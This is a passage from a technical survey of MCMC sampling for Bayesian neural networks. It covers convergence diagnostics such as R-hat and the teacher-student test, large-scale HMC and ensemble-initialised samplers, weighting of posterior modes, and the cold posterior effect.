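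Matthew Hoffman, a co-author of the HMC study, replied in the thread that if the chains mixed perfectly, R-hat should be close to 1 for the weights too. The units in a layer are interchangeable, so the posterior gives the corresponding weights of every unit the same distribution. In the |x| example, every chain that moved freely between the two copies would give w₁ a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.01. The R-hat of 14 therefore correctly indicates that the chains have not mixed in weight space, where neither has visited the other copy, and it is a false alarm only for someone who wants predictions.

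Hoffman also pointed out that a good R-hat is easy to produce. A sampler may shuffle the units at random after every step, which is a valid MCMC move because it leaves the posterior unchanged. In the |x| example, this would bring R-hat for w₁ down to about 1 without adding any new functions to the samples. The chains' predictions were more informative. They agreed on almost all test inputs, but would have agreed on every one if relabelling had been the only obstacle. Hoffman was not sure that anyone had ever drawn an unbiased sample from the posterior of a finite Bayesian neural network.

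Sommer and colleagues object to the usual checks on both weights and predictions. For the weights, one objection is that an average R-hat over all weights can look good while the chains still disagree in the first layer. This happens because R-hat divides by the variance within chains, which grows in the deeper layers, so R-hat falls there. For predictions, they object that R-hat gets worse when chains find different solutions. Their well-calibrated models had substantial differences between chains, which they regard as essential to good uncertainty estimates. R-hat also depended on the quantity monitored, and was often near 1.1 for the prediction error but considerably worse for the log-likelihood, which also reflects how confident each prediction is.

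They propose to check each chain separately. One check splits a chain into four pieces and computes R-hat across them, layer by layer. Another tracks the quality of the chain's averaged predictions as samples accumulate, and a researcher can stop the chain when the quality levels off. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) go further, calling weight-space checks uninformative for networks in which many weight settings give the same function and warning that function-space checks "can promote misleading homogeneity".

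The warning is fair as advice on using R-hat, because a researcher who keeps adjusting a method until all the chains agree may end up with chains that have all found the same solution. But disagreement in function space is still evidence that no single chain has covered the posterior. Checking chains one at a time discards that evidence, because it only tests whether each chain has settled where it is. In the cat example, a chain in each region would pass, although neither chain alone gives the right prediction.

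R-hat for the loss is a sensible check when a researcher ties the chains to one trained network to measure the loss around it, because the chains can't reach the relabelled copies of the network that can cause false alarms in global sampling. However, the chains usually all start at that trained network, so they may agree simply because none of them has moved far.

### Aligning permuted networks

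Matching the units of every sample to those of a reference sample undoes the relabelling and can make weight-space comparisons meaningful again. Xiao and colleagues did this before averaging weights. In the |x| example, swapping the units of the second chain lowers R-hat for w₁ from 14 to 1. If the chains still differ after a correct alignment, the regions they sampled are not just reordered copies of each other.

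It is hard to know whether the alignment is correct. A layer of 512 units has far too many orderings to try, so Xiao and colleagues use a matching algorithm. To test it, they shuffled a known number of units in a network's initial weights, then trained both the original and shuffled versions. The algorithm's reordering moved almost exactly as many units as they had shuffled. This is encouraging, but the two networks started from the same weights apart from the shuffle, and two posterior samples have no such shared starting point.

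On their HMC samples, alignment repaired most of the damage from averaging, but it is unclear whether bad matches or real differences between the samples explain the rest. A high R-hat after alignment could also have either cause. Reordering units also doesn't correct for rescaled ReLU units or for one unit that has split into several.

### Targets with known answers

Comparing chains can't reveal a bias that they all share. A researcher can check for one by running the sampler on a target whose correct answer is known, such as the badly scaled Gaussian in the previous section or, for learning coefficients, a deep linear network. If the estimate is wrong, the sampler is unreliable on that target at those settings. A correct estimate supports using the sampler on similar targets, but a real network may have barriers or batch noise that the test target lacks.

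Some averages are known even for an unknown posterior. The gradient of the log density averages to zero over any smooth posterior that vanishes far away, so a sampler whose gradients average to something else has not converged. Even the biased chain with ε = 0.4 passes this check, because its gradient is −w, which averages to zero. Multiplying the gradient by the weight gives a better check, because the product must average −1 over the posterior but averages −1.11 in this chain. A chain that explores one isolated region properly and misses all the others can still pass both checks.

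### The teacher-student test

The most demanding of these tests supplies something that is normally unavailable, an exact sample from the posterior. Piccioli, Troiani and Zdeborová (2023), in *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks*, set it up as follows:

1. Draw the weights w* of a "teacher" network from the prior.
2. Choose training inputs and let the teacher generate the labels, with noise as the likelihood prescribes. This gives a dataset D.
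3. Start one chain at w* and another at a point chosen without knowledge of w*.
4. Monitor a quantity such as the test error, and see whether the second chain settles at the same level as the first.

This works because the probability of drawing w* and then D is p(w*) p(D|w*), which equals p(D) p(w*|D) by Bayes' rule. Given the dataset, w* is therefore an exact sample from the posterior. The chain that starts at w* needs no burn-in for most quantities. The test error is an exception because it measures the network against the teacher, so it starts at zero and has to rise to its usual level before the comparison begins.

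Piccioli and colleagues used a network with 50 inputs, ten ReLU units and 2,084 training examples. Their Gibbs sampler redraws one group of variables at a time from its exact distribution given all the others. They first started a chain with all weights at zero. The gradient check suggested convergence after about 20 steps and R-hat after about 60,000, but the test error reached the level of the teacher's chain only after about 100,000 steps.

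Two chains from random starting points got stuck at a test error of about 0.001 and never came down to the level of the teacher's chain. R-hat for their predictions still dropped close to 1 and stayed there, so it was falsely reassuring in an actual network. A stricter reading might have raised suspicion. Piccioli and colleagues plotted R-hat averaged over all test inputs, and they note that its distribution was shifted further from 1 than for the chains that did converge. They didn't apply the 1.01 limit to the worst inputs.

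They also used the test to compare samplers on 72 artificial datasets. HMC on the ordinary posterior was the fastest when it converged, averaging about 130 seconds against 3,200 for the Gibbs sampler. But it converged about 20 per cent less often. All the samplers failed more often as the assumed noise in the labels fell. Comparing speed only on successful runs would have hidden these failures.

If the chains settle at different levels, at least one of them is not sampling the whole posterior. Even if they agree, both may be missing a third region or share a step-size bias. Repeating the experiment with many teachers can reveal the bias, because a correct sampler that starts from an exact posterior sample produces another one at every later step, so averages over the teachers should not drift. With a step size of ε = 0.4, the variance would rise gradually from 1 to 1.11.

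The main limitation is that the labels must be artificial. When Piccioli and colleagues used real images of handwritten digits, they had to rely instead on checking that the test error had stopped changing. If a sampler fails with a teacher's labels, there is reason to doubt it on real ones. But a sampler that succeeds may still fail on real labels, because they can produce a differently shaped posterior.

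### Why no check can prove convergence

A better diagnostic is unlikely to remove the problem altogether. Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, studied diagnostics that are given the complete rule by which the chain moves, its starting point, and a correct upper limit on the time it needs to mix. The diagnostic only has to distinguish chains that are close to their stationary distribution at step t from chains that are still far from it at some later step. They proved that a method that always did this quickly could also quickly solve a class of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. The task is probably even harder when the starting point is not given.

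The theorem is about the worst cases among chains with finitely many states, so it doesn't rule out a reliable check for some particular kind of network. Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can currently guarantee convergence for large Bayesian neural networks with a realistic amount of compute. They argue that the samples can still be a better approximation than the alternatives, and one can test this claim on predictions.

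Researchers can at least state which checks a run passed and on which quantities. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) does this for the test error and the estimated noise level, using four chains per sampler. On a small network, nearly all samplers had an R-hat of at most 1.01 and an ESS above 400. On a medium one, the ZigZag sampler's chains reached the same values from different starting networks, with an R-hat of at most 1.04, but the ESS was only 70 to 170, and the paper does not claim full convergence. The Boomerang sampler stayed close to wherever it started. Even for ZigZag, the test error was near its final value while the noise level was still mixing slowly, so checking only the test error would have overstated convergence.

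## How much of the posterior have the largest sampling runs covered?

In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues ran full-data HMC on a modern image classifier, using 512 of Google's TPU chips. They intended the run as a reference for judging samplers that use less computation, not as a practical method. For some years it was the most thorough attempt to sample the posterior of a realistic network. Later runs have sampled much larger networks with far less computation by starting many short chains from trained networks. The resulting predictions are often better than those of deep ensembles, but these runs provide less evidence about coverage than the 2021 experiment did.

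### The 2021 HMC experiment

Izmailov and colleagues' main network was a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, and their data came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They changed the usual training recipe so that the posterior would be well defined. They replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch, with a layer that treats each image separately. They left out data augmentation, the random alteration of training images, because it makes the likelihood random. They also replaced ReLU units with a smooth alternative, which raised HMC's acceptance rate, and used only 40,960 of the 50,000 training images, which gave each chip exactly 80.

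Izmailov and colleagues chose the length of each HMC trajectory based on how HMC behaves on a Gaussian. In the bowl-shaped potential of a Gaussian with standard deviation α, a frictionless particle oscillates with a period of 2πα. After a quarter of a period, its position depends only on its initial momentum, so the new sample is independent of the old one. They used the standard deviation of the prior, √(1/5) ≈ 0.447, which gives a quarter period of 0.702. With a step size of 0.00001, this takes 70,248 leapfrog steps per sample. This calculation is for the prior rather than the posterior, but most weights had nearly the same spread in the samples as in the prior.

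Every leapfrog step requires one pass through all the training data (an epoch). Three chains, each with 50 burn-in iterations and 240 kept samples, required more than 60 million epochs, while a deep ensemble of 50 networks required 25,000 epochs. One HMC sample took about an hour, so a chain took about 12 days. Larger steps would have saved time but caused more rejections. In a short test, increasing the step size fivefold cut the average acceptance probability from 72 to 46 per cent.

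Izmailov and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a different network, which classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They drew 400 samples from each of three chains, taking 24,836 leapfrog steps per sample.

### How well the three chains mixed

R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 per cent on IMDB. Izmailov and colleagues calculated R-hat without taking the square root, so for three chains of 240 samples, their limit of 1.1 corresponds to about 1.04 on the scale used in the previous section. This is still looser than the 1.01 that Vehtari and colleagues recommend.

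The remaining 9 per cent on CIFAR-10 could mean that some chains missed regions that others found, or that all the chains moved through the same regions so slowly that their averages still differed by chance. An effective sample size of about 13 per chain would be low enough to produce R-hat values around the limit.

The chains more clearly failed to converge in weight space. Most weights had a low R-hat, but some had very large values, so the chains were sampling different distributions.

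Izmailov and colleagues also plotted the posterior density on planes through sets of three weight samples. The plane through samples 1, 51 and 101 of a single CIFAR-10 chain had three separate peaks. HMC is very unlikely to jump between isolated peaks, so they concluded that the peaks are connected outside the plane. On the plane through one sample from each of the three chains, the peaks looked more regular and symmetric. The two plots would look similar if the chains had mixed fully, so the difference suggests that each chain stayed in its own part of weight space. On IMDB the two plots did look similar. One plane of each kind is weak evidence, but it agrees with the R-hat values.

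Izmailov and colleagues checked the burn-in by discarding longer and longer opening stretches of each chain and measuring how well the remaining samples predicted. On IMDB this made no visible difference. On CIFAR-10 the predictions improved slowly and levelled off after about 50 iterations, which they adopted as the burn-in. Those 50 iterations amount to 3.5 million epochs per chain, so even HMC settled slowly. After that, the chains may still have been drifting more slowly, or there may have been a barrier that none of them crossed. In the teacher-student test of Piccioli and colleagues, chains settled at a steady but wrong test error.

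With the total computation held fixed, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one. Izmailov and colleagues infer from this that barriers hardly obstruct HMC. The result shows that one chain can find most of the variety in predictions that three find, but it would look the same if all three had missed the same region.

They acknowledge that an undiscovered region could in theory contain most of the posterior, but say that for predictions they "cannot find evidence of non-mixing". This overstates their results, given the 9 per cent of probabilities above their limit. A fairer reading is that each chain covered much but not all of the same range of functions, and only a tiny part of weight space.

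### How far cheaper methods departed from HMC

Direct comparisons of predictions support this reading. Izmailov and colleagues counted how often two methods agreed on the most probable label for a CIFAR-10 test image. They also computed the total variation distance between the two methods' class probabilities, averaged over the test images. For each image, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. As a baseline, they compared one HMC chain with the other two combined.

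| Compared with HMC | Same label, CIFAR-10 | Total variation, CIFAR-10 | Same label, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another HMC chain | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% |
| SGLD with momentum and cyclical steps | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% |

The deep ensemble disagreed with HMC on 8.5 per cent of the images, but HMC chains disagreed with each other on 6 per cent. Some of that 6 per cent is ordinary sampling noise, because a small change in the averages can change the predicted label of an image with two nearly tied classes. The rest comes from incomplete mixing. Because the HMC reference is itself uncertain, a method could not be expected to match it on every image.

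Izmailov and colleagues conclude that a deep ensemble approximates the Bayesian average about as well as SGLD does, which is surprising because only SGLD is designed to sample from the posterior. They also warn against judging true Bayesian neural networks by the results of small-batch samplers.

The last column of the table comes from CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. HMC chains agreed on only 86 per cent of these, and their total variation distance rose from 0.074 to 0.133. The R-hat values above came from clean test images, so they overstate how well the chains agree on unfamiliar inputs, where people most want reliable uncertainty estimates.

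Accuracy was also a poor guide to how closely a method agreed with HMC. Cyclical SGLD was 89.63 per cent accurate and HMC 89.64 per cent, yet they labelled 7 per cent of the images differently. Most later studies report accuracy and similar scores but have no HMC reference, so they can't detect such differences.

### Many short chains from trained networks

In *Connecting the Dots*, Sommer and colleagues replaced a few long chains with many short ones. They trained several networks in the ordinary way, started a chain from each, and pooled all the samples. They used the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a version of HMC that sets the trajectory length automatically. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 16 units, and predicted numerical quantities in six standard datasets.

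The main score was the log predictive density, which is the logarithm of the density that the averaged prediction assigns to the true test value, averaged over the test set. Higher is better. On a dataset of aircraft wing noise, the deep ensemble that supplied the starting points scored 0.19. Sampling raised the score to 0.50 with ten samples and to 0.58 with 1,000. With 1,000 samples, the method beat the ensemble on all six datasets.

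The chains had a warm-up of only 100 iterations, compared with 10,000 for the best chains that did not start from trained networks. Most of the gain came with the first ten samples, so the gain probably reflects variation close to each trained network more than movement far through the posterior. In a similar example on the same dataset, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) report in their position paper that a deep ensemble needed 35 networks to match a single chain of 1,000 samples.

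Sommer and colleagues expect that a few chains can cover the distinct solutions, because the separate regions in their experiments appeared mostly in the early layers. Their runs that didn't start from trained networks predicted well with no more than 12 chains. Chains that do start from trained networks, however, may never enter regions that ordinary training rarely reaches.

### The microcanonical sampler

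NUTS took up most of the computing time in that work. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer and colleagues kept the trained starting points but switched to a faster sampler, in which a particle moves through weight space at constant speed. Its direction u is a vector of length 1, and for d weights it moves according to

dw = u dt

du = (I − uuᵀ) [ ∇log π(w)/(d − 1) dt + η dW ]

The gradient steers the particle towards higher probability, and the noise dW, with strength η, turns it at random. The factor I − uuᵀ removes the component of both along u, so the speed stays constant.

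The particle moves at constant speed, but its steering makes it spend the right amount of time in each region. Imagine a cloud of particles spread according to the posterior, with all directions equally common. As a particle moves in direction u, the log density at its position rises at the rate u · ∇log π. For the cloud to keep matching the posterior, it must become denser at the same rate. The steering does this by bunching the directions together. Each of the d − 1 directions perpendicular to u contracts at the rate u · ∇log π/(d − 1), which adds up to exactly the required rate. The noise only shuffles directions that were already equally common, so the posterior is stationary for any η.

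This holds for infinitely small steps. Finite steps introduce an error, which Sommer and colleagues control through the step size, without a Metropolis test. Each chain takes 50,000 steps for warm-up and tuning and 10,000 for sampling. At two gradients per step, that is 120,000 gradient evaluations, compared with about 1.1 million for NUTS. On their largest regression dataset, sampling took 20 minutes, compared with 153 for NUTS, and the scores were slightly better.

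The larger tests used networks with 850 to 106,190 weights. Sommer and colleagues reported both the average score of a single chain and the score of the pooled chains. Comparing the two is a simple test of coverage, because if one chain had explored the whole posterior, pooling it with others would only reduce sampling noise.

| Network, on images of clothing | One trained network | One chain | Deep ensemble | Pooled chains |
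|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,452 weights | 74.2% | 76.7% | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| 61,706 weights | 89.0% | 91.9% | 91.8% | 92.5% |

For the smaller network, sampling around one solution raised accuracy by 2.5 points, and pooling chains from different solutions added almost 12 more. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the single chains evidently missed much of the useful variety. For the larger network, one chain did as well as the whole deep ensemble, and pooling added only 0.6 points. Good coverage would produce this result, but so would starting points that all led to similar functions.

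Sommer and colleagues say that they rely on the deep ensemble for exploration and deliberately limit the computation around each solution. They also set the initial step size to the optimiser's learning rate, which keeps the early part of each chain near its starting point.

### Sampling a neighbourhood on purpose

Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, make the local character of their method explicit. They train a network, average its weights over the last few epochs to get a centre w*, and then sample from

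p(w|D) · exp(−|w − w*|²/(2ρ²)), with ρ = 1/√50 ≈ 0.14

The second factor pulls the chain towards w*, with γ = 1/ρ² = 50. Hitchcock and Hoogland use the same kind of pull to study the loss around one network. The chain bounces off the walls of a box that extends 6ρ from the centre in every direction, though it rarely reaches them.

The sampler is a Langevin method with momentum. Each step moves the weights along the momentum for half a step, with friction and noise, then changes the momentum using the gradient from one batch, and then moves the weights for another half step. The batch order is new. The sampler goes through all the batches once and then again in reverse, so that much of the error from the first pass cancels on the second. Paulin and colleagues prove that the resulting bias shrinks with the square of the step size, whereas with batches drawn independently at random it would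 shrink only in proportion to the step size. The proof requires a single-peaked distribution with bounded curvature. A strong enough pull towards w* makes the distribution single-peaked, and the box helps to limit the curvature.

Paulin and colleagues started four chains around each of 16 trained networks. R-hat for the training loss was close to 1, which they contrast with the slow mixing that Izmailov and colleagues found in 2021. But Izmailov and colleagues tried to sample the whole posterior and checked every predicted probability, whereas Paulin and colleagues sampled a small neighbourhood and checked the average loss. Their test was also easier because the chains started at random points around w* with standard deviation ρ, the spread that the pull towards w* would produce on its own. In any direction that the data and the prior barely constrain, the chains therefore started close to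 their target distribution.

The method improved predictions. Training took 20 epochs and sampling took 40. In 64 runs on each of three image datasets, ensembles of these chains were slightly more accurate than ordinary ensembles of the same size. They were also considerably better calibrated, meaning their predicted probabilities were closer to how often the predictions were right. On images of clothing, Paulin and colleagues also tried two samplers that aim at the whole posterior, using the same starting points and number of epochs. Both predicted worse than the local method. Giving up on coverage can therefore improve predictions within a realistic compute budget, and good predictions are not evidence that a sampler has covered the posterior.

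They say that the local distribution can be far from the full posterior. To address this, they combine many independently trained centres, which includes more solutions, but each chain still stays near its own centre.

### Small batches and larger networks

The microcanonical sampler needed gradients over the full dataset, which limited it to small problems. The 2026 paper by Sommer, Diao and colleagues adapts it to small batches. Random changes of direction don't alter the stationary distribution, so the adapted sampler turns using the batch noise instead of artificial noise. This is valid only if the batch noise is equally strong in all directions. Rescaling the weights removes only part of the bias from uneven noise.

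On a network with 428,000 weights, the basic version of the sampler diverged at every step size Sommer, Diao and colleagues tried. They added a guardrail that tracks the typical energy error and cancels any step whose error is in roughly the largest 2 per cent. The guardrail sets its cut-off from the chain's recent history and, unlike a Metropolis test, doesn't keep the posterior stationary. The researchers acknowledge that some bias remains, and consider exact correction generally intractable for samplers that use batches.

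According to the paper, the new sampler matches the full-data version on the small regression problems when both make the same number of passes through the data. The results support this for two of the three datasets. On the third, which covers building energy use, the new sampler's log predictive density was 2.02, compared with 2.20 for the full-data version, a gap much larger than the variation between repeated runs.

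On a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights, the pooled chains reached a log predictive density of −0.260 on CIFAR-10, compared with −0.303 for a deep ensemble. A cyclical version of SGLD, which raises and lowers its step size to move between solutions, was marginally better at −0.258. Several quite different samplers beat the ensemble when they start from trained networks, so the microcanonical dynamics don't explain the gain.

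Sommer and Rügamer collected this and other results in their position paper, to show that sampling now works at scale:

| Network | Weights sampled | Test | Without sampling | With sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | CIFAR-10, log predictive density (higher is better) | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| Vision transformer | 22 million | Ten-class photographs, log predictive density (higher is better) | −0.99 | −0.77 |
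| Wide convolutional network | 73 million | CIFAR-10, negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 | 218 million of 8 billion | Detecting unfamiliar text (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 | 218 million of 8 billion | Loss on English text (lower is better) | 4.20 | 4.40 |

The baselines are deep ensembles in the first two rows, a network with averaged weights in the third, and ordinary SGD for Llama 3. The results are good evidence that sampling large networks is feasible and often useful, though the language model got slightly worse at English. However, every entry measures the quality of predictions rather than how much of the posterior was sampled. Sommer and Rügamer call sufficient exploration of the posterior one of two core unsolved problems in the field, and say that in high dimensions a sampler's path stays confined to a local area.

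The other core problem is the computation needed to use the samples. Every prediction requires running each sampled network, which can take up to 1,000 times as long as running a single network, even when ten processor cores share the work. This encourages users to keep fewer samples, which tend to represent less of the part of the posterior that the chains covered.

### Are the solutions weighted correctly?

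Suppose the chains do reach every important solution. The Bayesian average also requires the right weight for each. If Z_k is the total of prior times likelihood over region k,

Z_k = ∫ p(D|w) p(w) dw, taken over region k

then the region's correct weight is Z_k divided by the sum of all the Z's. A chain that stays inside a region never measures Z_k. When researchers pool such chains equally, each region's weight is simply the share of chains that started there, which depends on how often training happens to end in it.

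In the earlier cat example, the two regions predict 0.9 and 0.2, and the Bayesian average is 0.62. If nine out of ten training runs end in the first region, the pooled chains predict 0.83. More chains would not help, because the split between the regions would just get closer to nine to one.

The correct weights may also be extremely uneven. If two regions have equal volume and equal prior density, but the networks in one have an average log-likelihood 0.001 higher per image, the difference adds up to 41 over 40,960 images. That makes the region about 6 × 10¹⁷ times as probable as the other. Differences in volume could offset or increase this imbalance. If one region dominates, equal pooling produces a distribution very different from the posterior. Equal pooling could still predict better, since it preserves a variety of solutions that the exact weights would remove.

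None of the ensemble studies above estimates Z_k, so their weights come from the starting points. In its experiments without trained starting points, *Connecting the Dots* departs even further from Bayesian weights by pooling only the chains that predict better than a linear model. The 2021 HMC study also pooled its chains equally, so it has the same problem to the extent that the chains didn't mix. Sommer and Rügamer list better weighting of samples as a promising research direction.

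Other methods estimate each region's weight, but so far only for small networks. One of them, tempered sequential Monte Carlo, draws a large population of parameter settings from the prior and raises the inverse temperature β from 0 to 1 in small steps. At each step it copies settings that fit the data well, removes those that fit badly, and moves the rest with a few MCMC steps. Each region gains or loses members according to both its fit and its volume. The method also estimates p(D), the sum of all the Z's. *Quenched Ensemble Sampling* (Yallup, 2026) proposes a variant that gradually lowers a ceiling on the energy instead of changing the temperature.

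Yallup tested both methods on an artificial distribution with 90 per cent of its probability in a narrow spike and the rest in a broad background. The tempered method missed the spike. Its estimate of log p(D) was too low by 2.3, the logarithm of 10, as expected when a method finds only a tenth of the total. Yet it had a higher effective sample size than the new method, which did find the spike. In ten dimensions, the tempered method produced about 48,000 effective samples per million gradient evaluations, roughly seven times the new method's 6,600.

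The two methods agreed on neural networks with 528 to 1,280 weights. Yallup used them to compare two types of hidden unit on five classification tasks, and their estimates of the log ratio of p(D) between the two types differed by at most 0.6. Their predictions also scored almost the same as those of 1,000 pooled NUTS chains. For the largest network, the average negative log-likelihood on test data was 0.458 with the new method and 0.457 with NUTS. Pooling the chains equally therefore did not noticeably worsen the average score on these tasks, though an average score can hide differences on individual inputs.

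Even these methods can assign badly wrong probabilities to a distribution's peaks in a single run. On a test distribution with two equal peaks in 200 dimensions, Yallup's method put an average of 63 per cent of the probability on one peak, with a standard deviation of 25 points across three runs. The tempered method averaged 52 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The smallest network in Sommer and Rügamer's table has more than 50,000 times as many dimensions as this test distribution.

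## Why do artificially sharpened posteriors often predict better?

In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian neural networks predicted much better with the posterior cooled well below T = 1. They named this the cold posterior effect. It was alarming because T = 1 gives the actual posterior. Either the samplers were failing, or accurate samples from these posteriors predicted poorly, in which case better samplers would not help.

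### Why T = 1 should be best

Suppose the true weights are a random draw from the prior, and the network with those weights generates the labels. Given the training data, the label of a new image then follows exactly the Bayesian average. In the earlier cat example, that average was 0.62, so 62 per cent of such images really would show cats. Predicting 0.62 gives an expected loss of 0.66, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. A cold posterior that keeps only the larger region predicts 0.9, and its expected loss is 0.94. In general, if p is the Bayesian average and q is any other prediction, the expected loss of q is higher by

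Σ p(y) log( p(y)/q(y) ), summing over the labels y

which is never negative.

This guarantee holds on average over many datasets, so a cold posterior can predict better on a single dataset by luck. But if it repeatedly predicts much better, the prior or likelihood is wrong, or the samples are inaccurate.

### The 2020 experiments

Wenzel and colleagues' main test used a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with a Gaussian prior of variance 1 on every weight. They sampled using a small-batch Langevin method with momentum, in cycles of 50 epochs. The step size fell to zero over each cycle, and they kept one sample at the end of each, for a total of 27. At T = 1 the averaged predictions had a loss of 0.358 and were 88.2 per cent accurate, compared with 92.2 per cent for a single network trained by SGD. Accuracy and loss both improved markedly once T fell below 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 the averaged predictions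 beat the SGD network.

The other test used the IMDB film-review network. At T = 1 it was 82.0 per cent accurate, with a loss of 0.425, and it did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

Wenzel and colleagues also found cold posteriors throughout the earlier literature, in two cases because of unintended tempering in the code. They knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1.

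They considered these possible causes:

- The sampler follows the Langevin dynamics inaccurately, is biased because it has no accept-or-reject test, or suffers from batch noise.
- The predictions at T = 1 vary so much between samples that 27 samples are too few.
- Data augmentation, batch normalisation and similar techniques distort the likelihood.
- The Gaussian prior is bad.
- SGD benefits from its starting point, and sampling destroys this benefit.

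They ruled out the last one by training a network with SGD, sampling for 500 epochs, and then returning to SGD, which recovered the original accuracy. They also extrapolated the loss at T = 1 to infinitely many samples, but it fell only to 0.341, still higher than the loss of the cold posteriors.

### Was the sampler at fault?

Wenzel and colleagues checked their sampler in two ways. In an accurate simulation, the average squared momentum of a group of weights should fall within a known range 99 per cent of the time. In theirs, it did so 98.9 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 95.4 per cent on IMDB. They also averaged weight times gradient, the test used to detect the biased Langevin chain in the section on convergence. With their sign convention, the correct value at T = 1 is 1, and they measured 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on IMDB.

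These readings limit how much batch noise can explain. Batch noise acts as extra heat, so lowering T could simply cancel it. In the earlier one-weight example, the stationary variance at temperature T is

v = (T + εs²/4) / (1 − ε/4)

With s² = 500 and ε = 0.0072, v is 1.9 at T = 1, and lowering T to 0.1 reduces v to 1. But the weight-times-gradient check would then give 1.9 at T = 1, about twice what Wenzel and colleagues measured. Batch noise might therefore explain an optimal T slightly below 1, but probably not one below 0.1. They also varied the batch size from 32 to 256 on CIFAR-10, and cold posteriors predicted better at every size. The smallest batches, which have the most noise, gave the best loss.

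Neither check can detect poor coverage. Wenzel and colleagues also compared their sampler with HMC, but only on networks with one to three layers of ten units. They generated the labels from the prior, so T = 1 had to be best on average, and it was with both samplers. Neither sampler used minibatches, so the comparison shows only that leaving out the accept-or-reject step did little harm on small networks.

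In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues gave more reason to suspect the sampler. They ran HMC on the IMDB network at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and T = 1 gave the best accuracy and loss. Colder posteriors were only slightly better calibrated. The comparison with the 2020 paper isn't exact, because they used a prior variance of 1/50 instead of 1. But they also reran the 2020 code with its default settings and got 85.5 per cent accuracy at T = 1, where the original paper had reported about 81. So the original small-batch sampler could also do well on IMDB at T = 1, and the advantage of colder posteriors there was fragile.

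On CIFAR-10 they did reproduce the effect with the 2020 code, but it disappeared when they turned off data augmentation. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (Noci, Roth and colleagues, 2021) concludes that sampling errors are unlikely to be the main cause, since the same small-batch sampler produces the effect with augmentation and not without it. The paper also cites *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020), which studies Gaussian process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula. A cold posterior can predict better there too, if the model assumes more noise in the labels than there is. Because no sampler is involved, the effect can occur without sampling error.

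### Data augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues ran the 2020 sampler with and without augmentation, using either batch normalisation or the per-image layer from their own HMC experiment.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Loss, T = 1 | Loss, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Per image | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
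| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Per image | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling improved predictions when the data were augmented and worsened them when they were not, regardless of the normalisation. The table also shows that augmentation barely helped at T = 1. With batch normalisation, it added half a point of accuracy at T = 1 and six points at T = 0.1.

Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, explain why. Suppose augmentation can turn each image xᵢ into K variants t₁(xᵢ), …, t_K(xᵢ). At each step the sampler uses one random variant of each image in the batch, so on average every variant contributes only 1/K of its usual gradient. In the limit of small steps, the chain samples from

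p(w) × Π p(yᵢ|tⱼ(xᵢ), w)^(1/K), multiplying over all images i and variants j

For example, suppose a network's output for one image has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label is 1 with a noise variance of 0.25. The posterior mean is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Suppose instead that the image has ten variants, and the network's outputs for them are unrelated. The original image's label then counts for only a tenth as much, which is equivalent to a noise variance of 2.5, and the posterior mean falls to 0.29. Cooling the likelihood to T = 0.1 restores the posterior mean to 0.8.

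If the ten variants are identical copies, the correct answer is 0.8 without any cooling, and T = 0.1 would count one label ten times. Real variants lie between these extremes, so this argument justifies a temperature between 1/K and 1. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann, 2022) proves in simplified settings that the temperature acts like an effective sample size. This effective size depends on how correlated the variants are and on how far the network already treats them alike.

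The 2020 experiment on CIFAR-10 used mirror images and shifts of up to four pixels, giving 2 × 9 × 9 = 162 variants of each image. Undercounting could justify temperatures down to about 1/162, or 0.006. Kapoor and colleagues found that T = 0.001 worked best for a ResNet-18 on the same dataset. If their augmentation was similar, undercounting can't be the whole explanation. They also cite Nabarro and colleagues, who built a valid likelihood for augmented data by averaging the network's outputs over the variants and still found a cold posterior effect.

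Wenzel and colleagues removed augmentation and batch normalisation in a 2020 experiment. Without them, accuracy was 87.8 per cent at T = 0.019 and 87.1 per cent at T = 1, and the losses were practically equal. They called the result slightly inconclusive, but still thought that augmentation probably didn't explain the effect, partly because the IMDB network had never used it. The later IMDB results weaken that argument considerably.

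### Curated labels

Aitchison blames the likelihood for a different reason. The makers of image datasets discard ambiguous pictures, so a label in CIFAR-10 carries more information than one person's opinion. In his simplified model, S people label each image independently, and the image enters the dataset only if they all agree. If a network with weights w gives the label y a probability of p(y|x, w) for one person, the probability that all S people choose it is

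p(y|x, w)^S

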